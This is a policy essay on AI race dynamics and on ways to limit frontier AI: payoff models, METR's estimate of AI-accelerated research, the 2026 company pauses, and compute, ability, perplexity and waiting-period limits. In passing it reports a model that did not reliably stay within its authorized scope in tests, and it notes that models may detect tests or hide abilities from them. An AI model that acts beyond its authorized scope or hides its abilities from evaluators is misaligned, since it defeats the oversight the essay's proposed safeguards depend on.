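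| Outcome for a country | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of payoffs, a country does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

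Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff for a mutual race partly because racing weakens capability restraint, the ability to slow or stop development. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. Methods for controlling a model work only up to some level of ability, so they also depend on developers being able to stop there. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. Supporters of racing rely on safety research to make the race survivable, so this objection applies even if they are right about everything else.

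The winner of a race would also face dangers that aligned AI does not remove, such as misuse or a war started by a rival that expects to lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country gains less from racing alone because a small lead may not let it dominate anyone. Rivals could steal the leader's model, train their own on its answers, or sabotage its data centers. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, a country that keeps to a limit and falls a few months behind loses much less than supporters of racing fear.

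The revised payoffs alone don't settle whether a country should hold back. If its rival holds back, the country gets 3 whether it races or holds back. If its rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A country that treated its rival's choice as fixed would therefore never do worse by racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case also depends on a country's own restraint making its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability *p* if the country holds back and probability *q* if it races. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *p*), and racing has 3 − 2*q*, so holding back is better if

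*p* < 2*q*/3.

If racing would make the rival certain to race too, holding back is better as long as the rival is less than two-thirds likely to race even if the country holds back. The two-thirds figure is illustrative, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, partly because human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, in which case holding back could still be better.

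### How permitted systems speed up stronger ones

A company can spend the money it makes from selling limited AI on going past the limit. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 stock market listing, the largest on record, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, as Tech Trenches' skeptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

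A company that stopped at a limit could spend its money on other things, but it would have to keep its customers, and the prices of OpenAI's models show how difficult that might be. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two models OpenAI released in November, scored 57 on a general index, about the same as September's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Sol cost $1.01 per task on that index, while Astra cost $6.24. Two and a half months after freezing its products in September, a company would have faced a competitor offering similar ability for about a sixth of the price. It could make its own models cheaper without exceeding a limit on ability, but it would still lose the customers who want the strongest model.

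From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much Anthropic's models speed up the development of new ones. It examined test scores of unreleased models and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

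METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI's help.

The most important finding for limited AI is that Anthropic's models mostly assisted researchers rather than replacing them. A rule against AI doing research on its own would have allowed most of this help. But the models that provided it were more capable than the ones Anthropic was selling. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A capability limit that covered internal systems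 might have ruled out some of them.

The estimate warrants caution. METR notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It adds that the index could understate future progress if AI takes over more kinds of research. Someone who looks only at the models Anthropic has released can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz concedes this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but thinks the unreleased models rule it out.

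Staff gave much higher estimates, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. The two figures are compatible. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55 percent of the work and didn't help with the rest, all the work together would take about half as long.

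Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

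METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

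Customers can use such models for AI research too. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates High for AI self-improvement, costs $8 per million input tokens, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). A developer that respects a limit can therefore speed up a competitor that doesn't, simply by selling to it. To prevent that, the developer would have to restrict how customers may use the model, or set the limit low enough that the model gives researchers little help.

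### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have made allowance for competition in their own safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. These conditions make a sudden collapse in standards less likely. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could still lower the others' standards a little at a time. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which teams keep responding to each other's small cuts in safety until they reach the equilibrium.

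Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the formula *s* = Δ/*e*, in which a team without a lead takes no precautions. Anthropic's policy is less extreme, since the company keeps many other safeguards whether or not it leads.

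In June Anthropic proposed a slowdown that all the leading companies would join. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the proposal depends on laboratories in several countries stopping together, with effective verification, and both the United States and China would have to take part. Tech Trenches dismissed it as "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one competitor would always refuse. That criticism is fair if Anthropic wanted credit for restraint, but a conditional promise can still be useful because other companies would know that they wouldn't be stopping alone.

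In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar appeal by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

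The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the statement is strong evidence that the pressure affects even the people leading AI development. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". However, the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, so someone could sign and still believe that companies should keep going for now.

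### The pauses of 2026

Several companies then slowed down without waiting for the others. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it began a broader pause, stopping the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later said it had done so at "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI now cites this cost as a reason for common standards.

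OpenAI also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is good evidence that a company will sometimes withhold a nearly finished product. But OpenAI had already built the model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the news. SecureBio had begun testing GPT-6.2 Astra by October 26, about a month after OpenAI announced the September pause. Either the pause was short or OpenAI had done much of the training before it.

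Anthropic acted earlier in the process, delaying the start of pretraining by six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research continued during the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and that Amodei calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

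Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it. If METR is right about the pace, stopping completely for six weeks would also forgo as much progress as Anthropic used to make in twelve weeks. The actual loss is smaller because research continues.

Anthropic told investors in its October 26 filing that it was postponing the pretraining of a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when pretraining starts. The post still accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in the filing would have legal consequences.

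Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. We can't tell how investors judged the delay itself, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic at the end of that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

While these companies held some work back, they and Google kept releasing stronger models. The scores below come from version 5.0.1 of an index by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Mynavi News reported them in November.

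| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 3 | about 57 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | by mid-November | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 9 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 17 | 62 |

Within eleven weeks, three companies had each released a model that scored higher than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article scornful of Amodei's plans. The last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, impressed many early users. In reactions collected by Mowshowitz, one programmer said it had solved problems that no other model, including Fable 5.2, could solve. Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call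 in September, so a company's support for a slowdown is poor evidence that it will release fewer models.

These releases don't prove that the pauses had no effect. Companies may have trained many of the models before the pauses began, and a delay in pretraining affects products only months later. If Anthropic's next model appears late and the others have used the time to overtake the company, its restraint will have put it at a disadvantage.

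The pauses count against the most pessimistic version of the race model, in which nobody ever gives up an advantage. They are much weaker support for the restraint claim, because each company decided for itself when it had done enough and none named a level of ability at which it would stop building. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June, but the company then trained stronger models.

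### Washington and Beijing

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September call. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China responded that it came from a "Cold War playbook". China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global rule-making. Later that month the two countries nevertheless agreed to discuss advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

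Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the two countries were not yet racing to AGI. They pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their best models. Trump's answer shows that at least one leader now talks about AI as a race. That matters even if China isn't racing, because a race can start just because each side believes the other will race.

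Amodei's answer to this rivalry is to stay ahead. In February 2025 he proposed export controls on chips to keep a two-year lead over China, with part of that time used for safety. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reported his argument that nothing would stop either country from pushing ahead if the two were level. By November 2026 he said the American lead was rarely more than six to 12 months, which leaves much less time for safety. He still supports export controls.

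In the race model, a larger lead makes the leader safer when everyone's ability is public. But the leader's safety level is the lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), so a policy that doubles both leaves that level unchanged. The reaction in the Global Times suggests that Chinese commentators already see the American approach as hostile. Export controls may still help, since they also slow the country that is behind. A supporter of limited AI has to weigh that benefit against the damage to any agreement that needs China's consent.

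States could also threaten to disable a rival's project if it goes too far. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, no country would build superintelligence because it would expect the others to stop it through sabotage, hacking or, as a last resort, missile strikes. This would let a country hold to a limit without trusting its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but worry that one side might wrongly believe the other was training a forbidden system and attack a data center, which could escalate to nuclear war. They also expect that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make progress without giant data centers, so the threat of attack would probably only delay a determined rival.

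## Making a limit bind every developer

The companies that slowed down in 2026 each decided how far to go and for how long. A shared limit would take that decision away from them. To set one, governments need a quantity that developers can't easily dispute or disguise. The main candidates are the computation used to train a model, the abilities it shows in tests, and its skill at predicting text.

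### Caps on training compute

Before starting a training run, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, and a large run needs thousands of specialized chips that few companies can make. A regulator can therefore apply a compute cap before a model exists, which is necessary if more capable systems are to stay unbuilt.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposed capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the training cap would allow a run about 50 times as large. The speed cap matters because a system can make up for modest training by working faster. A system running at the speed cap would perform 10²⁷ operations, the most the training cap allows, in about 116 days.

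MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 with much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would remain legal, but inspectors would monitor them. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are common Nvidia AI chips, would have to keep it in a registered facility. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. The treaty therefore doesn't need to cover smaller clusters, at least at first.

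### How a fixed cap erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a run at a fixed cap *C* achieves after *t* years what would have taken

*C* × *gᵗ*

at the start.

| Years after the cap begins | Efficiency grows 3 times a year | Efficiency grows 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times the original cap | 6 times |
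| 2 | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 216 times |

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which is close to the slower rate of a threefold improvement a year. If AI assistance doubled the pace of these improvements, as METR found for Anthropic's overall progress, the yearly improvement would be ninefold. After three years, the computation allowed under the cap could then achieve what would have taken 729 times as much at the start.

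Even at the slower rate, MIRI's cap would in less than three years allow a model as demanding as GPT-4, whose training run was roughly 20 times the cap's original limit. It would reach Aguirre's starting point in about 6.3 years, or 3.9 years at the faster rate. A lower cap therefore provides a few extra years before it is as permissive as the higher one was at the start.

A regulator could lower the cap on a schedule to keep ability constant. After three years at the faster rate, MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10²¹. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in less than four days, so a cluster too small to require registration could train a forbidden model. To prevent this, the draft treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training. That rule is harder to enforce than a rule about chips, because the research may need only a few people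 and a modest computer. The cap would still slow some of this research, because some ideas can be shown to work only in large training runs.

Compute may work better for choosing which developers to regulate. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed rules in June 2026 that would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would review these numbers at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on what models can do.

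In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating large AI developers as companies rather than setting rules for particular models. They point out that a product's abilities increasingly come from several models, the surrounding software and the computation used to run them, so a rule about one model's training soon goes out of date. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly. This approach could cover unreleased models and internal research, where much of the danger now arises. But it only determines which companies must obey a limit on AI, and the limit must also specify what they may not build.

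### Thresholds on tested abilities

Amodei had already compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and argued for mandatory technical testing like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for a law. Mynavi News describes its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train, internally use or release a new frontier model, and would disclose serious incidents.
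- A government agency, or outsiders it approves, would test and audit models. Authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its staff.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help improve its successor.
- Each level of ability would require matching safety and security standards, and authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that didn't meet them.

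An ability threshold is a more direct measure of what people are worried about than a compute cap is. If a new algorithm makes a small model good at designing weapons, the model crosses the threshold no matter how little computation its training used.

The disadvantage of a limit on capabilities is that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it. By the time a test shows that a model is over the limit, its weights already exist and somebody could steal them. To stop a training run in time, an authority would have to forecast the finished model's abilities or test partly trained versions along the way. It would also have to leave enough margin for the abilities that harnesses and further training add later.

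The effect of a limit depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. A model in that position could go ahead if authorities had to prove it dangerous before blocking it, but not if the company had to prove it was below the threshold.

Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, think that judging models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably determine what a model may become able to do. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." This objection is strong for the most capable models, which already pass many tests and may detect that the others are tests. For much weaker models, repeated failure on easy versions of a dangerous task is still good evidence that they can't do the task itself,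 so a low ability threshold is easier to enforce than a high one.

Amodei's thresholds also differ from the ceiling that limited AI requires, because a company could go past any of them once its safeguards were good enough. In Carlsmith's terms, the law would be meant to keep the frontier *F* below the safety range *R* while both rise.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes another measure, which is how well a model has learned to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. He argues that most new abilities come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to do this.

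For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N),

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Pachocki's figures are values of *L*, the log-perplexity per token, measured on OpenAI's own internal code, which the company keeps out of the training data. The last column of the table assumes that he used natural logarithms, as is usual in the field.

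| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. For example, they might need a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Further limits would follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

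A limit on perplexity has two advantages. Better algorithms lower a model's perplexity, so efficiency gains don't weaken the limit as they weaken a compute cap. Developers can also measure perplexity repeatedly during training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit instead of discovering afterwards that they had crossed it.

Pachocki himself lists four problems: perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, companies use different data, some progress happens outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

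Progress outside pretraining is the most serious problem for limited AI. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, grew roughly 50- to 60-fold. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

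Different companies' models are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 760. The one that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.76, while the one that uses 800 longer tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.95 and would look weaker than GPT-4. A developer could therefore use longer tokens to stay within a limit. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring the loss per byte of text instead, which would give both models the same score. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models only because it divides text the same way and OpenAI let it use the same test data.

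The choice of test data matters too, because a company could make its model score poorly on a test made of computer code by leaving code out of pretraining, then teach it programming. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph may partly result from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI tested on a small amount of data.

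The unknown floor makes it hard to interpret the size of a step. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so

*L* = *H* + *D*,

where *H* is the unpredictability of the text and *D* is how far the model falls short of perfection. If *H* were 0.6, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the shortfall. If it were 0.3, the same move would remove 13 percent. Two equal-looking steps on the graph may therefore bring very different gains in ability.

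*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that the more accurate of two models can have the worse perplexity, because a more confident model scores better only if its accuracy rises enough to match. For example, on ten yes-or-no questions, a less confident model might give its chosen answer a probability of 60 percent every time and get eight right, for an average loss of 0.59. A more confident model might give its chosen answer 99.9 percent every time and get nine right, but its one mistake would raise its average loss to 0.69. Perplexity rises with loss, so a perplexity limit would treat the more accurate model as the weaker one.

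Pachocki replies that many research teams have worked for years to reduce perplexity, and that doing so has consistently made models more intelligent. This is a good reason to track perplexity but a weaker one for relying on it alone, because he admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

A law could combine the measures and stop a developer at whichever limit it reached first.

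| Measure | When it can stop a developer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Better algorithms, and improvements made after training |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Reasoning, tools and other gains made after pretraining |
| Tested abilities | Usually after training | Abilities that nobody tests for or that the model hides |

Together they would cover more of the process, but only ability tests would detect gains made after pretraining, so the combination would still depend on good elicitation.

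### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei also wants to limit how quickly one model can be used to develop the next. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may use it for safety and security work once they have found it safe for internal use. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

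If every new model has to wait *W* days before helping to develop the next, at most 365/*W* generations can build on one another in a year. That allows 26 generations with a 14-day wait, 6 with 60 days and 4 with 90. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps a chain reaction from accelerating.

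Suppose the first new generation takes 180 days to develop and each later one takes half as long as the last, because AI does more of the work. The table gives the days per generation if developers make no progress during the wait.

| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 194 | 270 |
| 2 | 90 | 104 | 180 |
| 3 | 45 | 59 | 135 |
| 4 | 23 | 37 | 113 |
| 5 | 11 | 25 | 101 |
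| Total | about 349 | about 419 | about 799 |

A short wait hardly matters at first, but it takes up more than half of the fifth cycle. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the total delay would be smaller.

For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. Fourteen days is less than a fifth of that interval, while 60 days is most of it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei thinks even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

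Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety organization CivAI, thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short and told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The calculation partly supports him, because a wait limits how often developers can take a step but not how large each step is. Four very large improvements in a year could be more dangerous than ten small ones. The wait gives researchers time to examine each model, but it protects people only if a bad result can stop the next model.

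The exemption for safety work could also let capability research through. If a model finds a better way to train another model to follow instructions, the same method may make that other model more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides whether a project counts as safety work.

### What an inspector could check

Inspectors can count chips, follow their sale and measure how much electricity a data center uses, but it is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data center training a new model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes.

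That article compares Cold War arms-control agreements. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left underground tests legal because other countries could not detect them that way. The SALT agreements, which Amodei takes as a model for a speed limit on AI, capped missiles that satellites could count. Satellites cannot measure how quickly AI is improving itself. By this reasoning, a treaty on chips and large data centers is easier to enforce than one on research.

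Inspectors have to be inside the company to see more. Amodei wants permanent evaluators who can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would examine training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents. In October, Anthropic agreed to outside assessment by METR.

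With that kind of access, an evaluator could read the records of a training run to check a compute cap, and search the logs of a new model during its 14-day wait to see who used it and for what. To check perplexity, the evaluator could run the unmodified base model on secret text. Secrecy matters less here than in most tests, because a developer that trained on the text would lower its model's perplexity and bring it closer to the limit, which it would want to avoid. The evaluator would have to check that the company had supplied its real model and had not deliberately weakened it.

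An evaluator still couldn't inspect a data center that nobody has declared, find a good idea in a researcher's head, or prove that a company learned nothing about capability from a safety project. Developers could also learn to split a training run across many sites, each too small to require registration. And a public company may not feel free to publish information that outsiders need. Mowshowitz suggests that securities law might have kept Anthropic from releasing figures comparable to OpenAI's until December 14, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ended.

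### Whether a pause stores up a jump

A pause on training doesn't necessarily stop companies from buying chips or improving their methods. When the pause ends, a developer could use all the new chips and methods at once to build a model far more capable than any that people have experience with. Critics of pauses call this an overhang.

Suppose efficiency grows by a factor *g* and the supply of chips by a factor *h* each year. After a pause of *T* years, the first run could have (*gh*)*ᵀ* times the effective computation of the last run before the pause. If efficiency triples and the chip supply doubles each year, a two-year pause would allow a 36-fold jump. That could easily exceed the largest safe step in incremental deployment, which is the gap between the level at which faults become visible and the level at which they become catastrophic.

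The usual reply is that regulators should raise the limit in stages instead of ending it on a fixed date. If they let developers triple the effective computation of a run every six months, using up a 36-fold overhang would take four increases, or about two years. The recovery would take as long as the pause did, and companies would press to speed it up. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a plan, also staged, from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to require new safeguards before AI systems cross each of several thresholds.

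Chips also cost money, and companies would buy fewer if they couldn't use them to train stronger models. A treaty could also limit chip production, which would keep *h* low. Ideas are harder to restrict. Pachocki observes that researchers have sometimes overlooked simple insights for years, and he thinks AI could produce a great many of them in pretraining as early as 2027. Existing models might find such ideas during a pause, even if nobody was allowed to try them at full scale. The objection is therefore strongest against a short pause that covers only large training runs. It is much weaker against a ceiling that developers may not exceed at all, because the accumulated progress becomes dangerous only if somebody breaks or raises the ceiling.

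### Whether rules would favor large firms

President Trump asked in September when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by quoting the economist George Stigler, who argued decades ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A large AI company can afford auditors, evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor may not be able to afford.

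Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds exempt smaller developers. That exemption weakens the limit as training becomes more efficient, because a company with few customers and a modest research budget might eventually train a model as dangerous as today's largest. To bind every developer, a government would have to apply at least a few simple rules, such as the ceiling itself, to small firms, and it could pay for their tests.

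Large companies can also influence what the law contains. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organization that studies AI law, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He notes that the only federal bill its lobbyists had supported was an industry draft that would override certain state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says that federal law should mainly be a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this. Bullock proposes testing Anthropic by writing the bill Amodei describes and asking the company to support it publicly.

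### Countries that stay outside

A national law binds only developers that the country's courts can reach. Amodei would begin with coordination among companies in democratic countries, which would need an antitrust exemption to agree on a pace. He would then seek agreement with China in four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Meanwhile, he would restrict China's access to chips and stop Chinese companies from training on the answers of American models.

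The New Indian Express compares this plan with a two-player model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how much harm a loss of control would do, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. In one outcome both pause, and in another both race. In a third, both would prefer to pause but each fears the other will cheat. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

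The article places Amodei's plan in the fourth situation, because he expects China to keep going. According to the model, the sprint stops when the trailing country comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it did before, and restricting its chips doesn't change that view. If that is right, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing could do more to bring about a limit than export controls. Chips still matter for enforcement, since a country that can't obtain them can't easily train a large model in secret.

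MIRI's treaty would start with the United States and China and press other countries to join. Supporters can point out that few companies make advanced chips or the machines for producing them, which gives a few governments unusual influence over everyone else. That influence will weaken if more countries build their own chip factories or if AI development becomes efficient enough to use old chips. A country outside the treaty could also start from open-weight models, which trail the frontier by months and can't be recalled once released.

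### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban think pacing accepts too much of the danger. Sanders said that when a car is racing toward a cliff, you hit the brakes rather than just ease off the gas. His bill with Casar would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence.

A ban is attractive partly because tests are unreliable. If nobody can show that a very capable model is safe, having a regulator examine such models one by one makes little sense. A general ban would also end the yearly argument over whether a company's safeguards are good enough for the next level. Amodei, who opposes a halt, worries that it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

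A ban still needs a measurable threshold, however. The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, which a developer can't know for certain until the system exists. To prevent anyone from building such a system, officials would have to translate the definition into a limit on something they can observe earlier, such as compute, and leave a margin for error. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach. The bill's temporary pause suits this purpose better than the permanent ban because it would apply well before superintelligence.

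### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once voluntarily stopped a promising line of research. By 1973 they had learned to combine DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread a tumor virus or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

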